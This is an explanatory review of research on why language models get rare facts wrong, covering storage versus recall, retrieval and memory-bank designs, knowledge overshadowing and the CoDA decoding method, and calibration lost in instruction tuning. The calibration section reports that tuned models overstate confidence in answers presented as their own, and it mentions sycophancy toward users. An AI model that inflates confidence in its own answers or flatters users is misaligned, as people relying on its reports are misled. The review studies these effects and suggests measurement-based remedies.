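A model that gets a rare fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to produce it when asked. Older work usually assumed the fact was missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, researchers give it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and stop just before the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts at either task.

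To test whether the model also knows the fact, they remove the passage and ask four questions. For example, two ask where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer all four correctly in more than half of its attempts.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without thinking (writing out reasoning first). The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least viewed Wikipedia pages in the sample.

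| | Most viewed 20% | Least viewed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | about 96% | about 83% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that Gemini 3 Pro stored and could directly recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would rise only to 63%. If it had instead recalled the rare facts it stored as well as the popular ones, the 60% would rise to 80%. On these figures, most of the popularity gap comes from recall.

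However, the definitions of storage and recall exaggerate this contrast. Storage requires passing only one of two tests, which narrows the gap in storage, while recall requires answering all four questions correctly, which widens the gap in recall. If the four questions were independent, success rates of 96% and 89% on each question would produce the 85% and 63% in the table. The real questions overlap, so the gap on a single question is probably larger than seven points but likely smaller than 21.

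The effect of thinking is better evidence that models store facts they can't readily recall. In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, but only 5–20% of those they had not stored. The models could not look anything up, so the recovered answers must have come from their weights. A model could in principle work out an answer from other facts, but these questions require a single fact and little reasoning.

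Question order also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order. With multiple-choice answers, models did about as well or better on the reversed questions. They could recognise a link between two things in either direction, but had more trouble producing it in reverse.

A larger model stores more facts, but it may not be better at recalling them. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

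Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests more obscure ones, sorting questions into seven levels by how large a model must be to answer them reliably. A model needs fewer than half a billion parameters to name the capital of Norway, but at least 235 billion to answer a question about the history of Eliot, a town in York County. The top level contains questions chosen to be beyond every current model. Because these are ordinary questions, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it, but the strong dependence on size suggests that many of the most obscure facts are missing. Recall seems to be the main problem for subjects with a Wikipedia page, and storage probably matters more for subjects without one.

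### Models can recognise a fact before they can produce it

A model can also partly learn a fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari and its cure, Hoibalbali. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could judge if a proposed cure was right. In every model family, models could judge a proposed cure before they could name the right one. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to judge a proposed cure declined more slowly.

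The researchers looked for the same order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training text is secret, using facts that get different amounts of coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Guessing gets half of such judgments right, so the 84% and 50% are not directly comparable. But a model that knew 68% of the scores and guessed the rest would also average 84%, so GPT-5.4 still seems better at recognizing scores than recalling them.

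The experiment with invented facts used short, clean sentences and models that had already finished pretraining, so the timing may differ for facts in ordinary web text. Davidson and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often the leading models answered correctly, which complicates the case for thinking. However, their test varied the amount of thinking, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with none at all, and a fact such as a basketball score offers little to reason from.

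When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one too. A model that checks its own answers from memory may therefore approve an outdated fact.

### Retrieval for unpopular subjects only

If a model can't recall a fact, a system can supply a document that states it. Mallen and colleagues tried this by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and placing the top passage before the question. They searched with BM25, which matches words, and with Contriever, a neural network trained to match meanings. With Contriever, GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA rose by 7 points. Given Contriever's passages, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 alone.

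With retrieval, GPT-3 also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. The table divides the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly with and without a passage retrieved by Contriever. The figures in brackets show how often the passage contained the right answer.

| | Right with passage | Wrong with passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without passage** | 24% of questions (83%) | 10% of questions (14%) |
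| **Wrong without passage** | 17% of questions (88%) | 49% of questions (11%) |

The passage corrected 17% of the answers and made 10% wrong, a net gain of 7 points. The harmful passages usually didn't contain the answer, and they led GPT-3 to get questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Popular subjects are more at risk because the model already answers many of those questions correctly, so a passage can spoil more answers than it can correct.

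Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive Retrieval. The system looks up the subject's page views and searches only if they fall below a threshold. It uses a separate threshold for each kind of relationship, chosen to give the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions. The threshold may be low for questions that ask for a country, which the model can often guess, and higher for those that ask for a film director.

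The best version scored 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. For popular subjects it had GPT-3 write a background passage from memory before answering, and for the others it used Contriever. The method also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3, because shorter inputs cost less. Small models gained little because they knew so few of the answers that it was best to search almost every time.

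A rule that always chose correctly between GPT-3's answer from memory and its answer with Contriever would have been right on 51% of the questions, the sum of the three groups in the table where at least one answer was right. Page views can't achieve this because they measure how popular the subject is, not how well known the particular fact is. If a question asks about a minor detail of a famous person's life, the system may let the model answer from memory. The thresholds also have to be set again for each new model. ConfQA instead searches when the model's own confidence is low.

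Better search would make the choice less important. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, the weakness on rare facts disappeared. Passages found by BM25 improved accuracy on both common and rare facts, with the largest gains on rare ones. More recently, *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found that adding Wikipedia pages made smaller Llama and Qwen models more accurate on obscure subjects in English.

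### Teaching a model to look facts up during pretraining

Adaptive Retrieval adds documents to a finished model, which has already used part of its capacity to memorise facts. Some researchers instead try to keep rare facts out of the main model from the start. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing them in a database. The version published in 2026 calls the design limited memory language models, a more accurate name because the model is meant to memorise less.

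The researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. They trained a smaller model on the results and used it to mark the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples and a new version of the text with database lookups written into it. For example, in a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the date is preceded by a query for his date of birth and the result from the database.

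Ordinary pretraining would reward the model for predicting the date. This training procedure leaves the reply's tokens out of the loss, so it does not reward memorising the date. The model still learns to write the query and to continue the sentence after the reply. When the finished model writes a query, the system finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model then continues the sentence.

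Zhao and colleagues trained small models on the same Wikipedia text, with and without database lookups. They then measured the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported. For a model with 382 million parameters, lookups raised this share from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. About two-thirds of the claims were still unsupported. With the database switched off, the share fell to 12.8%, which suggests that the database supplied most of the gain.

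Lookups did better than ordinary retrieval on biographies but worse on completing factual statements. On biographies, a model with 355 million parameters scored 23.9% using lookups, and a similar model given four Wikipedia articles scored 20.1%. On factual statements, retrieval scored 75.8% and lookups scored 58.7%. The comparison may not have been fair, because the retrieval model's scores without any articles match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different text.

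A database makes facts easy to correct or delete. In a test with invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the entries for some of them, and the model lost those facts without getting worse at anything else. But a model with 8 billion parameters has to annotate the whole training text, and every lookup adds tokens to both training and use. An inexact match can return the wrong value. Triples also work much better for a date of birth than for an explanation or a sequence of events. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the format so that the system can store free-form text, and extends the training beyond Wikipedia to general web pages.

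### Apple's memory banks

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) pairs a small model, which is always active, with a much larger bank of extra parameters. The bank stores rare facts as numerical parameters instead of readable entries, and the system loads only a few of these parameters at a time.

The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then repeatedly divided each group into 16 smaller ones until there were four levels, with 65,536 groups at the bottom. Each group can have its own block of parameters. When a question arrives, the system follows the closest topic down through the levels and adds the matching blocks to the model. In the main experiments, which used the top three levels, a model with 160 million parameters received 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion.

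The same procedure selects the blocks during training, so a block about chemistry changes only when the model trains on related documents. This should protect rare facts from being overwritten by unrelated text, which Zucchet and colleagues saw happen in their small models. The effect was clearest in a test on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the elements that appear least often in the training text, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% without the bank and 83% with it.

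The table gives average scores on seven tests that call for more specific knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Size of main model | Alone | With Wikipedia passages | With memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32.8% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| 410 million | 38.5% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 46.9% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

The models with a memory bank were also trained on twice as much text. That explains little of their lead, at least for the 410-million-parameter model. In a separate comparison, doubling its training without a bank raised its score only from 40.9% to 41.1%, while the bank raised it to 45.9%. The retrieval system in the table was simple, though, and the models had no post-training to help them use the passages. The seven tests also include some of everyday common sense, so the averages don't measure only knowledge of rare facts. Under the table's conditions,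 the 410-million-parameter model scored 45.7% with both methods, compared with 41.6% with Wikipedia passages alone and 44.5% with the bank alone.

The bank adds little to the running time but needs a lot of storage. With the bank in ordinary computer memory, the 1.4-billion-parameter model took 1,070 milliseconds to generate 40 tokens on one H100 graphics chip, compared with 1,017 without the bank. That model's bank takes up 42 gigabytes, twice as much as the Wikipedia collection used for retrieval. Training the 160-million-parameter model together with its bank took up to 1.7 times as much computing as training the model alone.

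Developers can also add a bank to an existing model. This raised Gemma 3 270M's score on atomic numbers from 1.7% to 49.2%, but left Llama 3.2 1B at 96.6% because it already answered nearly all the questions correctly. The blocks are harder to correct than a database. A developer can delete Napoleon's date of birth from a list of triples, but in Apple's design the date is spread across numbers that also store other facts about similar subjects.

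## Knowledge overshadowing: how a common fact displaces a rare one

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, its answer is sometimes the right answer to a more common question. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a famous singer in North Korea. The model names Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. It responds to "famous" and "North Korea", but "singer" has too little effect on the answer. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, an idea they introduced in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024).

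The singleton bound concerns facts that never appeared in the training text. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments, the models gave the common answer to the rare question even though the rare fact appeared in the training text and nothing there contradicted it.

### Defining overshadowing

The prompts "A famous leader in North Korea is" and "A famous singer in North Korea is" differ only in their distinctive parts, "leader" and "singer". The rest is the shared part. Overshadowing occurs when a model responds to the prompt with the rarer distinctive part by giving the answer that belongs to the more common one.

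Zhang and colleagues measure it with two rates. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer to the common prompt, where it is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives that same answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR

If a model names Kim in 90% of attempts when asked for a leader and in 45% when asked for a singer, R is 0.5. Dividing by RR adjusts for models that haven't learned the common fact and so can't confuse it with anything. R counts only this kind of error, so a model that invented a singer's name every time would have an R of zero.

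Two more quantities describe the training data and the prompt:

- **Relative popularity, P = m/n**, where m is the number of training statements with the common answer and n is the number with the rare one.
- **Relative length, L**, the length of the shared and distinctive parts together, divided by the length of the distinctive part. In the singer prompt, six shared words and one distinctive word give L = 7.

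In one of their training sets, which has a ratio of 5:1, five questions about where different events took place all have the answer Dubai. A sixth question, about the toy maker Majorette moving its headquarters, has the answer Istanbul. A model that always answered "Dubai" would be right on five of the six. The events and places are artificial, so these answers are "true" only in the sense that the training set is consistent. Popularity here means that many questions share an answer, whereas in PopQA it means how well known a single subject is.

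### The log-linear law

Real text states the same fact in too many ways for anyone to count them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore built statements from random tokens, so that nothing in a prompt hinted at its answer except what the model had seen in training. They trained models from scratch on this material, changing one quantity at a time. P ranged from 2:1 to 100:1, L from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. When P or L was not the quantity under study, it stayed at 5:1. (The paper gives the amount of training text as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another.)

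In each case R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

S is the number of parameters. The constants α, β and γ set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which each line reaches zero.

Multiplying P by ten always adds the same amount to R:

α log(10P/P_c) − α log(P/P_c) = α log 10

The law therefore predicts the same rise from 1:1 to 10:1 as from 10:1 to 100:1, although the first step adds nine common statements for each rare one and the second adds 90. If α log 10 is 0.2 and R is 0.4 at 10:1, then R is 0.2 at 1:1 and 0.6 at 100:1. Halving the imbalance from 100:1 to 50:1 would then lower R by only 0.06.

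The straight line can hold only over a limited range, because a hallucination rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. The runs started at a ratio of 2:1, so the value at 1:1 is an extrapolation. The hallucination rates that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, from existing models they fine-tuned, give an idea of how far the line can be trusted.

| Model and training data | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
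|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Pythia 1B, random tokens | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, times of events | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J 6B, locations of events | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |

The last two steps are both doublings, so the law predicts equal rises. With random tokens, Llama 2's rate rose by 10 points and then by 4, as it neared the ceiling. On the locations of events, GPT-J's rate rose by 12 points and then by 24. A line through Pythia 1B's first and last values would give an impossible rate of about −22% at 1:1. Greater imbalance clearly produces more overshadowing in these models, but the logarithm only approximates the shape of the curve.

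In 2025 Zhang and colleagues tested whether the law also holds for sentences rather than random tokens. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about times, places and gender, and on tasks involving negation, logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. They compared the hallucination rates with those predicted from the random-token runs. The average relative error was 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on meaningless text. But the researchers set the ratios in these tests themselves. They acknowledge that nobody can yet measure P precisely for real-world knowledge, so the law can't yet be used to predict the errors of a model trained on the web.

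They also offer a theoretical explanation, based on an upper bound on a model's error on new examples of the common pattern. The bound gets tighter as the number of common statements grows and as the shared text gets longer. They argue that a pattern that generalises well also spreads to prompts where it is wrong. This supports the direction of the effect but not the law itself, because the bound depends on the square root of the number of common statements rather than the logarithm, doesn't include model size, and concerns errors on common statements rather than rare ones.

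Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in real text using OLMo 7B, because its training text is public. When they asked it for famous homosexual marriages, its list included Barack and Michelle Obama. By their count, the training text mentioned heterosexual marriages about four times as often as homosexual ones. They also asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when someone opened it. It answered 0% to a short version of the question. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, which is the answer to the famous puzzle. These few chosen prompts show that such errors occur in ordinary models, but not how often.

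### CoDA: amplifying the neglected word

A system can try to increase the influence of a neglected word in the prompt, but simply repeating the word doesn't seem to work. In the 2024 experiments, repeating the neglected condition left Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate on questions about celebrities at 83%. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the probabilities with Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge (CoDA), which needs no further training or outside source.

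The table works through the singer prompt with invented probabilities, treating each name as a single token.

| Candidate | Probability with "singer" | Probability with "singer" masked | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| A general | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| A real singer | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.61 |

1. **Mask a token.** The system runs the model on the full prompt, then again with one token hidden, here "singer".
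2. **Keep the plausible candidates.** In each run, a candidate must have at least 1% of the probability of the most likely one. The real singer passes this test only when the prompt includes "singer". Such candidates are called escaping tokens.
3. **Compare the two runs.** For candidates that pass both times, the score is log(probability with the word / probability without it). An escaping token has no usable second probability, so the system substitutes the lowest one among the candidates with negative scores. That is 0.02 here, and log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61.
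4. **Decide whether the word is overshadowed.** The system adds the negative scores to the scores of the escaping tokens. The total here is about 0.7. A positive total marks the word as overshadowed, and otherwise the system masks another token and tries again.
5. **Choose the answer.** Once it has found an overshadowed word, the system picks the candidate with the highest adjusted score. The real singer wins, although Kim was six times as likely in the original run.

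Subtracting what the model would have predicted without "singer" leaves what the word contributes. The 1% rule stops the system from choosing a very unlikely candidate just because the word made it slightly more likely. The search can be slow because a 50-token prompt may need up to 50 extra runs.

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 percentage points in exactly right answers on three tests, compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Each figure is the best single result on its test.

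| Test and model | Greedy decoding | Best other method | CoDA | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow, random tokens, Mistral 7B | 21.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs, Llama 2 7B | 28.8 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | 8.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 | 18.3 |

CoDA's gains average 24.8 points on Overshadow, 8.7 on MemoTrap and 16.7 on NQ-Swap across both models and all the reported parts of each test. The three headline gains shrink to 14.9, 7.2 and 7.6 points when CoDA is compared with the best other method in the table. CoDA comes first in every comparison, but more than half of its answers in the table are wrong, and it becomes less effective as P and L increase.

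Two of the tests also have little to do with factual accuracy. MemoTrap's proverb questions require a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts". NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in a document with a different name and counts the replacement as correct, so it rewards following the document even when the document is false. CoDA changed scores much less on ordinary factual questions. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, while its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 42.7% to 41.2%. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on such questions, or CoDA can't correct the errors that overshadowing causes.

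### Do larger models overshadow more?

The third part of the law, that R rises with model size, has the weakest evidence and is surprising, since large models are much better at recalling facts. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Zhang and colleagues tested five sizes of the open Pythia models. The average hallucination rate was 77.3% for the smallest, with 160 million parameters, about 78.5% for each of the next three, and 82.1% for the largest, with 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 10:1, the middle model had the lowest rate of the five. Llama 2 and Mistral, at 7 billion parameters, averaged about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size.

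The evidence that size improves recall comes from much larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of the references. References were more accurate when the model was larger and when scholars had written more about the topic. In 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, these two factors explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

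Both findings can be true, because R measures one kind of error and accuracy counts them all. Consider two imaginary models:

| | Common question: right | Rare question: right | Rare question: common answer | Rare question: other error | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.4 |
| Large model | 90% | 40% | 54% | 6% | 0.6 |

The large model answers far more questions correctly. Its R is higher because when it is wrong, it mostly gives the common answer, while the small model's errors are scattered. The large model is better for users, but its mistakes may be harder to spot because they are familiar names.

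R also depends on the stage of training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-token experiment with Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured R after every pass through the data. In many settings, R rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Larger models reached the peak sooner but recovered faster.

Their explanation is that common statements account for most of the model's error at first, so training mainly improves those. Once the model has learned them, rare statements make up more of the remaining error, so training improves them more. As R fell, some of the model's attention heads, which produce the attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues studied, began to focus on the distinctive token.

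This result suggests that overshadowing is more a sign of incomplete training than a permanent effect of model size. If so, a single value of R depends as much on when training stopped as on P. Huang and colleagues suggest that the effect persists in commercial models because their training text is so large and varied that the models never train enough on rare facts. They haven't tested this, and the largest model in their study is tiny by current standards.

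### When the model knows both facts

Overshadowing could also happen when a model answers a question, even if it has learned both facts well. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many errors remained even when the model answered the separate questions correctly.

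A similar problem arises with everyday decisions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. No rare fact is involved, since every model has learned that a car wash is for cars. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

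Hu and colleagues call this inference misalignment and prove that the model favors the more frequent association if the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. That condition comes close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive clue. The theorem describes what happens when a model falls back on frequency, but not how often that happens.

An overlapping group, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), tested the role of frequency directly in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They invented 50 pairs of people and gave three existing models extra training on facts about them. The more often a fact appeared with one person, the more the models later favoured that person. This result, from newer models and a different design, supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that frequency causes the effect. The strength of the effect varied about tenfold between models, from a slope of 0.05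 for Llama-3.2 to 0.53 for Ministral-3, so a law fitted to one model may not fit another.

Tong and colleagues also found that strong associations are just as common when the model answers correctly. When they neutralised a keyword in the scientist questions, the model's preference between the two candidates shifted by an average of 0.45 where it had been wrong and 0.50 where it had been right. The clearer difference was that pairs of keywords pushed the model towards opposite candidates more often in questions it got wrong (19.3%) than in those it got right (13.7%). A popular association therefore produces an error only when it outweighs the other evidence in the prompt.

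Some hallucinations have little to do with frequency. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models match medical terms to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. The correlation between a concept's frequency and how often models hallucinated its code was only −0.04. The frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may differ from the models' training text. The study also measured each concept's frequency on its own, whereas overshadowing depends on frequency relative to a competitor. Still, balancing the training data would probably do little to reduce errors like these, but looking up the code in the official list would prevent a model from inventing one.

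## Six models before and after instruction tuning: how calibration is lost

Wrong answers do less harm if the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Base models often do this on multiple-choice questions, but they lose much of this ability when developers train them to be assistants.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic questions that are hard for language models. But in an early sign of the problem, accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option.

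In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model post-trained on human preferences. Its calibration looked very poor, but adjusting a single number, the temperature T, largely fixed it on three different tests. This correction raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, the value they used, probabilities of 97% for one option and 1% for each of three others become about 68% and 11%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that temperature can't correct.

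OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then documented the loss of calibration in a leading commercial model, with plots from before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that later reports mostly omit such measurements, so most of the newer evidence comes from open models whose developers release both versions. Calibration also differs between generations of models. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

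### Three versions of six models

Post-training changes a model's weights. A finished assistant also receives its input in a different layout, the chat template, which contains markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the two changes separately in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

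The experiment used four-option questions from MMLU and a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). Each model was tested in three setups: the base model with a plain-text prompt, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with the chat template. Confidence was again the probability of the answer's letter. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, so an ECE of 0.20 appears as 20.

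| | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% → 74.5% |
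| **Average** | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 68.1% → 72.9% |

Tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. Average accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. The effect of tuning on ECE varied widely between models, with an increase of only 2.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 32.2 for Gemma 3 4B. In the two Llama models, the template raised the ECE about as much as tuning did.

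Gemma 3 4B's result is about as bad as it could be. A model that is right 58% of the time and always completely certain has an ECE of 42 points, almost exactly what Gemma scored with the template. (The paper describes its ECE as covering the confidence in all four options, but an always-certain model would then score only 21 points, so the published values seem to cover just the chosen answer.)

If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives a model's average confidence. The sum is between 97% and 99% for the other tuned Gemma model and both Qwen3 models. This would explain why the smaller model in each of these families has the higher ECE, since it makes more mistakes and assigns almost full confidence to all of them. The sum is lower for the Llama models, at about 86% and 90%.

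### Confidence in an answer shown as the model's own

Most users never see the probability of an answer letter, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence. They used P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". For each question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the proposed answer. They placed it either in the assistant's reply, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The table gives the average ECE across the six models, in percentage points.

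| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 | 39.3 | 34.0 |
| Tuned, answer shown as the model's own | 28.8 | 60.8 | 50.1 |
| Tuned, answer shown as the user's | 19.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

On average, models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, depending on the method. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, when it expressed confidence as a percentage, to 46 points for Qwen3 30B, when it used phrases. The researchers call this ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would instead make confidence higher for the user's answers.

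The same pattern appeared on grade-school maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose ECE was 8 to 11 points higher for answers shown to it as its own.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to let the model answer as usual, then copy its answer into a new user message and ask how likely that answer is to be right. This takes an extra request but no training. With P(True), it removes about half of the calibration gap between tuned and base models. With phrases, the tuned models are better calibrated than the base models, although base models have had no training in following such requests.

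The test probably overstates the remedy's benefit. Only one in four of the proposed answers was right, so a calibrated model would average 25% confidence. The tuned models averaged between 50% and 79% for answers shown as their own and between 34% and 61% for answers shown as the user's. Any change that lowered confidence across all answers would therefore have reduced the ECE. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether moving the answer also helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. It seems to help in some cases. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

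The experiment also gives little evidence about answers that a model has worked out itself. At least three of the four options shown as "its own" were ones it would not have chosen, so the effect comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, the researchers also wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and the word "your" may account for part of the gap.

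### Why predicting text produces calibrated answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) try to explain why base models are calibrated even when they answer in free text, though nobody trains them to be. To measure confidence, they have the model answer a question 50 times and use a second program to group the answers that mean the same thing. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, in whatever words, the confidence is 70%.

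The explanation rests on cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that pretraining minimises. Suppose that when a model is 70% confident, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Treating all other answers as one group, its average loss on these questions is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would be smaller:

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

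This change only requires multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by the same factor, about 0.64, and rescaling. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, at any level of confidence, can lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues' argument about δ uses the same logic, but for a single cut-off.

The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The adjustment above is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it generates the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation.

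The researchers tested these ideas in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets each of maths problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single word or a full sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice tests.

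Base models lost their calibration on maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning first, as the theory predicts, and became underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it was only slightly more common than the others because the 50 attempts often gave different answers. Writing out reasoning can therefore disturb calibration even without post-training.

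Another experiment examined the mechanism more directly. The researchers added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained these weights to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. This is fairly strong support for the theory, because the prediction concerns only what the model will answer, not whether the answer is right.

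### What rewards and preferences change

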